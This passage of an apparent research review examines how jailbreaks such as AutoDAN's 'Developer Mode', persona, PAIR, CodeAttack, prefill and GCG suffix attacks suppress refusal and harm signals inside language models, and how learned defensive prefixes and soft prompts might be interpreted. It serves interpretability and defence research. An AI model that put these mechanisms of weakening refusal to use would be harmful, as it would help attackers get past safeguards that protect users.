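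Still, the experiment shows that a model can refuse without using any known refusal direction. The Llama-2 result may be a weaker example of this. Removing one direction disabled most refusals when there was no safety prompt, but most of the protection remained when the prompt was present, without any change to the weights. If a learned prefix had the same effect, it would do more than strengthen a signal that an attacker can weaken again.

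### The smallest changes that restore refusal

The studies so far average over many prompts, so they could miss differences between jailbreaks. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead ask what would have to change for a particular jailbreak to fail. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak of that request, then searches for the smallest set of internal changes that restores the refusal.

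LOCA makes its changes along the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, one token at a time. The two prompts usually differ in length, so it first pairs each token of the jailbreak with one from the original request, repeating or skipping tokens as needed. Let h be the jailbreak's activation at some token and h₀ the matching activation from the original. LOCA estimates the effect of patching feature v at that token as

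d = (∇L · v) × ((h₀ − h) · v)

L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its first word are from those on the original request. If the gradient along v is −0.5 and the two activations differ by 2 along v, the patch should lower L by about 1. LOCA picks the token and feature with the most negative estimate, replaces that component of h with the one from h₀, and recalculates everything before choosing the next.

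In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight such changes restored refusal on average. It took about nine in Gemma-3-27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma-2-2B, mostly in later layers. Two earlier methods, which average the gradient over all tokens and choose every feature at the start, usually failed even after 20 changes. LOCA also became much worse when Kumar and Ahuja changed it to work this way.

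LOCA's six changes aren't directly comparable with one refusal direction. Each change affects one feature at one token, whereas Arditi and colleagues added their direction at every token of the prompt, often 50 to 200 tokens. LOCA can also change the same feature at several tokens. The number of changes measures how concentrated the explanation is, not how many refusal mechanisms the model has.

A single refusal direction doesn't fully account for one AutoDAN jailbreak, which got Llama to explain how to buy guns illegally by telling it to act in a "Developer Mode". At layer 11, strengthening a feature that normally responds to harmful requests, at a template token just before the reply, did not restore the refusal on its own. Adding a second change at the same layer did. At a punctuation mark in the prompt, it weakened a feature associated with requests to write code.

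This jailbreak therefore seems to have suppressed a signal of harm and added a signal of something harmless. At layer 3, the explanation needed five changes and was much harder to interpret. One change weakened a feature for website cookies and newsletters. The last strengthened a feature that responds to harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect, and Kumar and Ahuja think they may have misinterpreted that feature.

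LOCA's test of success is also fairly crude, because it counts a refusal as restored when the reply's first word matches that of the original refusal. In Llama, the original request and its jailbreak already led to the same first word, such as "I", in about 10% of pairs. A separate check of complete replies to 50 jailbreaks also favoured LOCA over the earlier methods, but only after all 20 changes. Pairing the tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order, which would be odd if the changes restored information specific to each token. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in the original request carry similar information about safety.

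As with steering, a change that restores refusal does not necessarily reverse what the jailbreak did. LOCA uses values from the original run instead of arbitrarily large ones, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), which studies attacks that supply the start of the reply, also found no single direction that cleanly controls refusal.

### Testing a learned prefix

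Researchers could apply LOCA to defensive prefixes with little modification. They would pair a successful attack on the undefended model with the same attack on the defended model, then search for the fewest changes that reproduce the defence. If most of these changes lay close to the refusal direction, that would support the strengthening view for that attack. If the changes varied widely between attacks, no single direction could describe how the prefix works.

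A simpler experiment would remove the refusal direction with the prefix in place, as Arditi and colleagues did for written prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time without the prefix and 5% with it, and that removing the direction raises the rate without the prefix to 90%. If the rate with the prefix also rises to about 90%, the protection depends on the refusal direction. If it rises only to 25%, either most of the protection does not depend on that direction or the removal was incomplete. Repeating the test with several directions removed would help distinguish these two explanations.

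The reverse experiment would copy only the component along r̂ from a defended run into an undefended one:

x′ = x + (r̂ · x_defended − r̂ · x) r̂

If this brings the refusals back, movement along the direction is enough to protect the model. A prefix could pass this test and still work after the direction is ablated, if it also pushes along other directions. Such a prefix would act through the refusal direction, but an attack that suppressed that direction wouldn't necessarily defeat it.

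For DRO, researchers should ablate both r̂ and the direction used in DRO's own loss. The two could differ by 31 degrees, as in the earlier example with unequal variances, and ablating only one would then leave about a quarter of any shift along the other.

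## Does the model still recognize harm when an attack succeeds?

A model might comply with a harmful request because nothing in its activations marks the request as harmful, or because it represents the harm and complies anyway. If the model still recognizes harm during an attack, a defence only has to reconnect that recognition to refusal. Otherwise, the defence must first restore recognition. Written safety prompts don't seem to improve recognition, so against an attack that erases it, they could only make the model more likely to refuse all kinds of requests.

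An adversarial suffix can't erase the model's recognition of harm everywhere, because it leaves the activations on the request's own tokens unchanged. Any loss must occur at the suffix's tokens, at the template tokens or in the reply.

### Accuracy and signal strength

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found that Vicuna-13B still recognizes harmful instructions when an adversarial suffix makes it comply with them. They paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and applied principal component analysis to the differences between the model's activations on each pair. The resulting direction classified over 90% of new instructions correctly. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added an adversarial suffix, even though the model then complied with most harmful instructions. They concluded that the model complies for some reason other than mistaking these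 instructions for harmless ones.

They then added the harm direction to the model's activations while the suffix was in place. Refusals of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 81%, and the model still followed 92% of harmless instructions, down from 98%. They made the same change for both kinds of instruction, so the model must still have distinguished them. It may have relied on more than harmfulness, since the harmful and harmless instructions used to find the direction came from different collections and could also differ in style.

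Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B to about its level on harmless requests, and they point out that this appears to be the opposite of the other team's result. They also derived their direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so the directions' different names don't explain the conflict. Each result comes from one model and one suffix, which could explain the conflict, but the two teams also measured different quantities.

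A suffix can suppress the harmfulness signal without reducing classification accuracy. Suppose harmful requests have an average score of 10 along some direction and harmless ones average 2. If a suffix lowers every score by 8, the averages become 2 and −6. A classifier that compares two requests with the same suffix is as accurate as before, because the gap is still 8. But harmful requests now average 2, as harmless ones did without the suffix.

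In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) measured the strength of the harm signal in Vicuna-13B and three other models. They computed a harmfulness direction from 352 harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. Successful jailbreaks substantially lowered the activation's similarity to this direction at the end of the instruction in most of the models, and the drop was largest in Vicuna-13B. The jailbreaks included GCG, which succeeded on 86% of requests in Vicuna-13B. It is therefore plausible that both earlier results are correct, and that successful jailbreaks weaken the harm signal but leave it strong enough to separate harmful from harmless requests.

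But the size of the drop didn't predict whether an attack succeeded. Placing the request among several poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops in Vicuna-13B but succeeded on only 33% of requests. Telling Qwen 14B to act as an evil confidant caused a smaller drop and succeeded on 97%. It is also unclear whether the direction captured harm or refusal, because Ball and colleagues took it from a template token, where the model may already represent its decision about whether to refuse. A direction averaged over all the tokens gave similar but mostly weaker results.

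### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token. At each position, they located a cluster of harmful instructions that the model refused and a cluster of harmless ones that it accepted. Harmful instructions that the model had accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last template token. Harmless instructions that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern.

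Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to track harmfulness, while those just before the reply seem to track the model's decision. Arditi and colleagues measured suppression just before the reply, so their result doesn't show whether the model still recognized harm earlier in the prompt.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals can't show that the two directions play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's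 judgement of harm. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because if that direction pushes the model towards negative replies, it would favour "No" whatever the model's judgement.

In their experiments, jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness signal. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier.

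Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 models, using the fact that models often disagree about what to refuse. For two models A and B, they took only the requests that exactly one of them refused. Let p be the probability that A's harm score is higher for a request A refused than for one it answered, and let q be the same probability for B. Their statistic is

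Π = p + q − 1

B answered every request in this set that A refused. If both scores depend on the request in the same way, p = 0.6 implies q = 0.4, and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, p and q can both be high. For example, if p = 0.70 and q = 0.75, Π is 0.45. Mishra and colleagues got a Π of about 0.45 when they used each model's own probability of starting with a refusing word as the score.

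Their results support the distinction between the two positions. Scores from the last template token followed the model's refusals, while scores from the last instruction token were largely independent of them. But on requests with new wording, persuasive framing or a jailbreak-style wrapper, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked requests by harmfulness more accurately than the original Latent Guard in every model. Stronger probes on the models' activations only matched classifiers trained on general-purpose text embeddings.

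The harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction may therefore contain little information beyond the wording itself. This makes it harder to interpret the signal's survival under a suffix attack. A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in the prompt word for word, so a signal that depends on wording could survive even if the rest of the network no longer treated the request as harmful.

### Harm features and refusal features

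In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues examined individual features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to follow harm and refusal separately through an attack. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on refusal. They treated the features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the more specific ones as harm features.

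The harm features helped activate the refusal features. Setting the harm features to strongly negative values reduced refusal-feature activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Making the same change to 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by 5% and 19%. A jailbreak could therefore prevent refusal by weakening the harm features or by acting on the refusal features directly.

Yeo and colleagues tested which happens by comparing reworded harmful requests with blunt versions that the model refused. The table shows how much less active the features were on the reworded requests.

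| Model | Outcome of the attack | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Failed | 10% | 5% |

Recognition of harm mostly survived successful attacks in Llama, but Gemma's harm features lost about half of their activity, mainly at the final template tokens. Some of Gemma's harm features may be closer to refusal features, since all the candidates came from features near the refusal direction. Rewording a request also removes some of its harmful language, so it could weaken harm features more than adding a suffix would.

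GCG didn't work on either model, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire. These reduced refusal-feature activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, the more the suffix suppressed the refusal features, the less difference it made to also suppress the harm features. The suffix may have stopped the harm features from activating the refusal features, but there was also less refusal activity left to remove. For example, if suppressing the harm features always halved refusal activity, it would remove 50 units from a starting level of 100, but only 14 after a suffix had reduced the level to 28.

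### Attention heads that stay active

Yin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with attacks including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept those that succeeded on a request the model otherwise refused, which left 378 for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. They then measured how much each early and middle-layer attention head contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction.

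About 20 heads in each model contributed much less under attack, and more than 60% of them were in the first four layers. To test their causal role, Yin and colleagues pushed the output of eight of these heads against the refusal direction on plain harmful requests. Attack success rose from about 0% to 95% in Llama-3 and 82% in Llama-2. Pushing about 20 random heads gave only 4% and 10%. So interfering with a few heads is enough to prevent refusal, though real attacks may also work in other ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found that jailbreaks weaken safety-critical heads in Llama-2, and that different attacks weaken different heads.

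Other heads became more active under attack. Yin and colleagues describe them as an important source of "robust harmful features", internal signals of harm that the attacks don't eliminate. The attacks alone reduced average activity in the middle and later layers by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3, so the signal persisted in a weaker form. When the researchers also suppressed these heads, activity fell by a further 18% and 14%.

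But the persistent activity may not mean the model recognizes harm. Yin and colleagues measured it along the refusal direction, which doesn't separate harm from refusal. They also averaged absolute values, so a head pushing strongly against refusal counted as active. And the heads that became more active responded mainly to the attack text, not the request, so they may detect something suspicious about the attack.

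The better evidence that the model still recognizes harm comes from a larger group of heads, 80 in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2. These heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and their activity changed relatively little under attack. The analysis pools all the attacks, so it doesn't show whether this holds for GCG alone.

### Different jailbreaks suppress different signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pooling results across attacks could hide large differences between them. The paper measured harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at a template token, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. An attack that gives the model an unrestricted persona left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed refusal. PAIR's rewritten requests did the opposite, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both signals. The paper didn't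 test GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it.

The model complied with PAIR's successful attacks even though its refusal signal was active, which is difficult to reconcile with a simple view of refusal. The main comparison used layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. The two directions are much more similar around layer 12, so the choice of layer can affect whether an attack seems to suppress one signal or both.

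The harmfulness signal reappeared once the model began to write a harmful answer, strongly for the persona attack and PAIR, and less strongly for CodeAttack. A defence could use this signal to stop an answer partway through, even if the attack had hidden the harm in the prompt. The signal's return doesn't show that the model had recognized the request as harmful, because the harmful text in the answer could have caused it.

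HARC, the defence that Chua and colleagues propose, fine-tunes the model to connect harmfulness with refusal. For a harmful prompt, the main loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the activations' cosine similarities to the two directions and m is a target value. A similar loss applies during the reply. The defence reduced average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in both models. But each term rewards raising one signal separately, so this loss doesn't make refusal depend on recognized harm. Training can restore a missing harm signal, and another loss term directly rewards refusals. HARC's success therefore doesn't show that reconnecting the two signals would be enough.

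### Attacks that write the start of the reply

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreeable opening, and the model continues from there. The prompt doesn't change, so every activation on it, including those at the template tokens, is the same as without the attack. Kwon used prefill attacks to test whether a model can comply when its harm signal is at full strength.

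In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. For the harmful requests the model complied with, the average harm score from a probe at the last prompt token was 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Results were similar in three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters and in a 14-billion-parameter model. Recognizing harm therefore does not guarantee refusal. It still has some influence, because with a weaker prefill, the model was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores.

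Kwon then tried to restore refusal during the attack. Copying the model's own refusing state into the first half of the reply restored refusal in 74% of held-out cases, compared with 0% for a random control. Adding only the harm direction, to strengthen the model's recognition of harm, was less effective. It restored refusal in 42% of held-out cases, compared with 13% for random directions of the same size.

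The prefill seems to work largely through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text in the way it began, and these results don't mean that it actively suppresses refusal. Kwon also tested a base model, which has had no safety training. Blocking the early part of the model's reply from attending to the prefill reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%.

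Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked both signals through the prefill. They measured refusal along directions associated with words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and harmfulness along a direction associated with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened during the prefill, and by its end refusal had fallen to the level for harmless text, while harmfulness remained above that level. They call this refusal-state erosion. Their finding is compatible with Kwon's result because Kwon measured harm before the prefill began.

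Their defence, J-Anchor, records both signals just before the reply and sets a target for refusal:

target = ρ × max(refusal before the reply, harmfulness before the reply)

The constant ρ controls the strength of the intervention. When the refusal signal falls below the target during the prefill, J-Anchor raises it again. A strong harmfulness signal can therefore produce refusal even if the original refusal signal was weak. The defence greatly reduced attack success in four models. It is a more direct example than HARC of reconnecting recognized harm to refusal.

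### Why a suffix is a harder case

A suffix comes before the template tokens, so it can change the signals that J-Anchor records there. Suppose ρ = 1 and a plain request produces a refusal signal of 3 and a harmfulness signal of 4, which gives a target of 4. If a suffix reduces the signals to 0 and 0.5, the target is only 0.5, and the defence restores very little. Reading harmfulness at the last token of the original request would avoid this problem, but the defender would have to know where the suffix begins.

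For the same reason, Kwon's results show that an attack can succeed without weakening recognition, but they don't show that optimized suffixes leave recognition intact. The 74% restoration rate may not apply to suffixes either, because a suffix can affect the template tokens and the later reply in ways that a prefill doesn't. The direct evidence suggests that suffixes weaken the harm signal near the reply but leave harmful and harmless requests distinguishable. That evidence comes mostly from Vicuna-13B, whose safety training was relatively weak.

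A defensive prefix has an advantage over defences that act only near the reply, because it could strengthen the harmfulness representation on the request's tokens, where a suffix can't undo the change. The suffix could still keep that information from reaching the reply. Researchers could test for both effects in PAT or DRO by measuring the harmfulness representation at the last token of the request, with and without the prefix, and again at the template tokens after adding a GCG suffix. If the prefix strengthens the signal on the request but the suffix still removes it near the reply, the defence fails to protect the transfer of information from the request to the reply.

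## Can the learned tokens be read as instructions?

A developer can read a written safety prompt and form some idea of what it should do. A learned prefix is a list of vectors, so researchers have tried to translate such vectors into words. An accurate translation might show what instructions a prefix contains. Most translations so far have been poor, and even a good one would leave much of the mechanism unexplained.

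### Replacing each vector with its nearest word

The simplest way to read a learned vector p as text is to find the vocabulary token whose embedding e is closest to it. Researchers measure closeness by Euclidean distance |p − e|, dot product p · e, or cosine similarity.

In 2021, Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the five tokens nearest to each vector in their original soft prompts. The five were usually closely related, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The neighbours of random vectors were less closely related. But the words nearest to the learned vectors, read in order, made little sense as instructions.

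The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the prompts started from the embeddings of real words. A vector that stayed near "completely" would have "totally" as a neighbour whatever it had learned. The task's possible answers are stronger evidence, since they appeared among the neighbours even when the vectors hadn't started there. Words like "science" and "technology" were also common in prompts for a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature and science. The nearest words may therefore indicate the topic and the expected output without forming an instruction.

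They can also be completely wrong. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five text-classification tasks while pulling the vectors towards an unrelated text:

loss = task loss + γ × |P − E|² / n

P is the prompt, E holds the embeddings of the chosen text, n is the number of vectors, and γ sets how strongly the vectors are pulled towards that text. The 62 texts included random sentences and instructions for other tasks. On four of the five tasks, the words nearest the learned vectors overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with unrestricted prompts. With one prompt, the model sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task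 worked no better than pulling them towards irrelevant text.

This is possible because each word is the nearest one for a whole region of the embedding space. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (0.6, 0.5) and (8, −3) are both closer to the first word, but they are very different inputs to the network.

Khashabi and colleagues created the mismatch deliberately, so their results show that nearest words can mislead, but not how often they do after ordinary training. They also found it hard to match a chosen text without losing accuracy when they used only four vectors. The result is therefore less certain for the five DefensiveTokens, though matching was easier with larger versions of GPT-2. Chen and colleagues want model providers to release DefensiveTokens for other developers to use, which creates a security risk because a dishonest provider could release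 vectors that cause malicious behavior but have reassuring nearest words.

### Prompts that still match their starting text

DRO starts from a written safety prompt and tunes it to move the model's activations along a refusal direction. The learned prompts stay close to their starting text without being forced to. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* reports the nearest words for 24 DRO prompts, one for each combination of eight models and three starting texts. By Euclidean distance, the nearest words matched the starting text exactly for 18 prompts and differed slightly for the other six. The dot product also gave almost the same words as the starting texts.

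The models' behaviour had changed much more. In Orca-2, the words nearest to one prompt's learned vectors were all the same as in the original prompt, but compliance with a set of 100 harmful questions had fallen from 22% to 1%. Replacing the vectors with those words would restore the original prompt and its 22% compliance rate, so the words don't explain any of the improvement.

The six prompts that did change are no easier to interpret. For one Mistral model, the only change was from "and" to "iNdEx", and compliance on AdvBench dropped from 62% to 6%. For a later Mistral model, "should not include" became "should have include" in a sentence about harmful content. Taken literally, the new text asks for harmful answers, but compliance still fell from 3% to 1%.

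Zheng and colleagues conclude that training generally keeps the vectors close to where they started. The vectors moved by an average of 0.38 to 0.90, depending on the model and text, but it is hard to tell how small that is without comparing it with the distances between words. An unchanged nearest word doesn't show that a vector stayed close to its starting point. Suppose a vector starts at one word, and a second word is 1 unit away. If the vector moves 10 units at right angles to the line between the two words, it ends up 10 units from the first and √101, or about 10.05, from the second, so the first is still nearer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to the line between any two given words, so a vector can move a long way without changing its nearest word.

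A move that really is small can still have a large effect, because training can coordinate changes across many entries. Suppose a prompt has 100 vectors of 4,096 entries, and raising any one entry by 1 would change the model's refusal score by 0.001, up or down. If training shifts every entry by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the score, each vector moves by only 0.005 × √4,096 = 0.32. The total effect is

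0.005 × 0.001 × 409,600 ≈ 2.0

which takes a request from a 50% chance of refusal to about 88%. Shifting the entries by the same amount in random directions would typically change the score by about 0.003. Distance in embedding space is therefore a poor guide to how differently the model will behave, and rounding to the nearest word can delete exactly the part of the vector that training added.

DefensiveTokens have the opposite problem, because they are so large that no word is close to them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values of a token's entries add up to at most 47 for an ordinary token and 4,332 for an average DefensiveToken. An average DefensiveToken is therefore at least 4,285 away from every word, or 99% of its own size. This makes the nearest word almost useless as a description, and Chen and colleagues don't report nearest words. They trained one version that started from a written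 instruction to follow the system block and not the user block, and that version would be a better candidate for this kind of reading.

### How much of the effect survives in words

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a translation should be both faithful, meaning that the words reflect what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand them. It suggests measuring faithfulness by the distance between the vectors and the words, by the difference in the model's outputs, or by the difference in task performance. For the DRO prompts, the words might be close to the vectors but perform far worse on the task.

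They also state that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest words loses all of its performance gain, though their main experiments don't measure this loss. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) measures it in a model that finds objects in images. The researchers trained one to three vectors for each of nine datasets, using ten annotated images per dataset, and then replaced each vector with its nearest word. The average detection score, out of 100, was 8.9 without learned vectors, 13.1 with them and 9.9 with the nearest words.

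According to the paper's main text, the substitutes retain most of the adaptation, but by these averages they retain about a quarter of the gain. The appendix puts it at about a third for the six datasets where the substitutes beat the score without any learned vectors. Even this gain may have little to do with the words' meaning, since the nearest word was usually a space, the token from which training had started. As with DRO, replacing a vector with its starting token undoes the training. Any remaining gain would have to come from the extra space or from another difference in prompt setup.

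A smaller experiment in the same paper shows even more clearly how little the nearest tokens can reveal. The researchers trained four prompts of ten vectors each, two to make a language model add a list of numbers and two to make it multiply them, with no written instruction. The model's answers were exactly right 86% to 100% of the time. For all 40 vectors, the nearest token was the same rare musical symbol, so a reader couldn't have told addition from multiplication or guessed that the task was arithmetic.

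### Having the model describe its own prompt

Nearest-word methods look at each vector before the network has processed it. InSPEcT, the method that Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, propose, uses the activations that the model computes from the whole prompt. It is a form of activation patching with four steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at its positions at some layer.
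2. Write a second prompt that contains several examples of task descriptions with their possible answers, followed by one placeholder token for each soft-prompt vector.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, replacing the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it processes the soft prompt as a task description, it should follow the pattern of the examples and put that description into words.

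Ramati and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for classification tasks. One very good description, for a prompt trained to classify film reviews, was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". They scored each description by the share of the task's answer labels it contained and by its word overlap with reference descriptions. The best contained every label and had an overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9.

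To assess faithfulness, they compared these scores with how well the prompts worked. More accurate prompts generally produced better descriptions, as expected if the descriptions reflect what the vectors do. But accuracy and descriptions could both improve during training for separate reasons. Descriptions also score higher when they include the labels, which soft prompts seem to store fairly directly, as Lester and colleagues found. A model given the words "positive" and "negative" and several examples of classification tasks could guess the rest of the description.

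In a second test, Ramati and colleagues looked for something they hadn't put into the task description. They trained ten prompts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which some words happen to occur more often with one answer. They then used the same patching procedure to have the model describe which features each prompt used. As training went on, the misleading words became more common in the descriptions, while two comparison groups of words became slightly less common.

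Ramati and colleagues then measured the bias in the model's answers. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" belong to one class but the model assigns 70% of them to it, the bias is 5 percentage points. The average bias was positive when the description mentioned the word and close to zero when it didn't. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the first test provided, because the descriptions revealed a flaw in the prompts. They acknowledge that it is still a correlation, and suggest testing for causation by changing the description, turning it back into vectors, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

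The arithmetic experiment suggests that context also affects whether a model can describe learned tokens. When the researchers asked the model about the ten vectors alone, the answers were incoherent. When they put a list of numbers after the vectors, as in training, the model often named the right operation. The quality of the description didn't track the quality of the prompt. One addition prompt produced the right answer 96% of the time, but the model most often described it as a sequence-completion task. In the successful cases, the vectors may have made the model start adding the numbers, and the model may then have described what it was doing without separate access to what the vectors mean.

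For object detection, the researchers had the model, with the learned vectors present, describe the objects in each image, then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. This instruction scored 12.5 on average over 20 datasets. An instruction produced the same way without the vectors scored 12.2, so very little of the first instruction's value came from the vectors. The vectors themselves scored 14.7.

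### Unreadable strings

The tokens in an optimized string are already in the vocabulary, so they translate exactly into words, but the words may mean nothing to a person. Patel and colleagues give several examples from RLPrompt, a method that uses reinforcement learning to search for strings. With the string "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", a small language model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 81% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

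They then rewarded RLPrompt for finding strings that a larger language model considered more probable, to try to make them readable. Accuracy fell to 71%, and the new string was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". A longer one mostly repeated "Site" and "Manager". The reward made the strings more predictable without making them meaningful, so this experiment is better evidence that probability is a weak measure of readability than that good prompts can't be readable.

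These strings clearly carry information that the model can use. Adversarial suffixes do too, since they shift activations towards identifiable concepts and sometimes work on models that the attacker never used. But a string can steer a model without being equivalent to any sentence. To test whether a string s behaves like a readable prompt t, researchers can compare the probabilities of the model's replies y over many inputs x:

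D = average over x of KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p(y | s, x) )

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low D on a wide range of inputs would mean that the string and the sentence have nearly the same effect on the model's replies, though the model could still process them differently.

An instruction to begin the reply with agreement is at best an incomplete translation t of a GCG suffix. The attack optimizes for that opening, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes still helped the attack when the reply already began that way.

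### What a description would say about a defence

No one seems to have published a reading of any defensive tokens except the DRO prompts, whether by nearest words or by InSPEcT. But Chen and colleagues did search for a readable alternative to DefensiveTokens, using TextGrad, in which a language model repeatedly revises a written prompt. They rewarded prompts that resisted injections and produced good answers. The table shows attack success on TaskTracker and the win rate on SEP, another benchmark. A 50% win rate means that a judge rated the answers equal to those of the undefended Llama3-8B.

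| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, written prompt | Attack success, DefensiveTokens | Win rate, written prompt | Win rate, DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 16.4% | 0.25% | 0.27% | 1.1% | 51.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 26.6% | 20.3% | 0.19% | 36.3% | 53.8% |
| Falcon3-7B | 27.7% | 28.1% | 0.27% | 47.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.2% | 33.7% | 0.25% | 36.1% | 50.5% |

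On Llama3-8B, the written prompt stopped as many attacks as the vectors did, but it ruined the model's answers. On the other models it gave little or no protection. The search ran for only 150 steps, so a better prompt may exist. Still, if the vectors stood for an ordinary English instruction, a search like this should probably have come closer to matching their effect.

To work on DefensiveTokens, InSPEcT would need examples that are general instructions, such as answering in French or keeping replies short, instead of classification tasks with labels. Recording the activations would be easy because the vectors come before everything else, so their activations are the same for every input. But for the same reason, the recordings would contain nothing about how the prefix affects the model's processing of the user's instruction or the injected text, and much of the defence may happen there.

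If the model's output described the vectors as an instruction to ignore commands in the data, that would fit the reduced-influence view. It couldn't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues' written reminder has essentially the same meaning and gave no protection on TaskTracker. The description also wouldn't show how the model identifies a command, so the prefix could still rely on position or wording. An incoherent description would be just as inconclusive, since the arithmetic vectors were unreadable by themselves yet made the model do ordinary addition.

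A description of the learned tokens would be more useful if it predicted behaviour that researchers hadn't used to find it. The description "treat questions in the data as text" would be doubtful for Llama 3.1, because Hermon and colleagues found that DefensiveTokens more often made the model leave such questions out.
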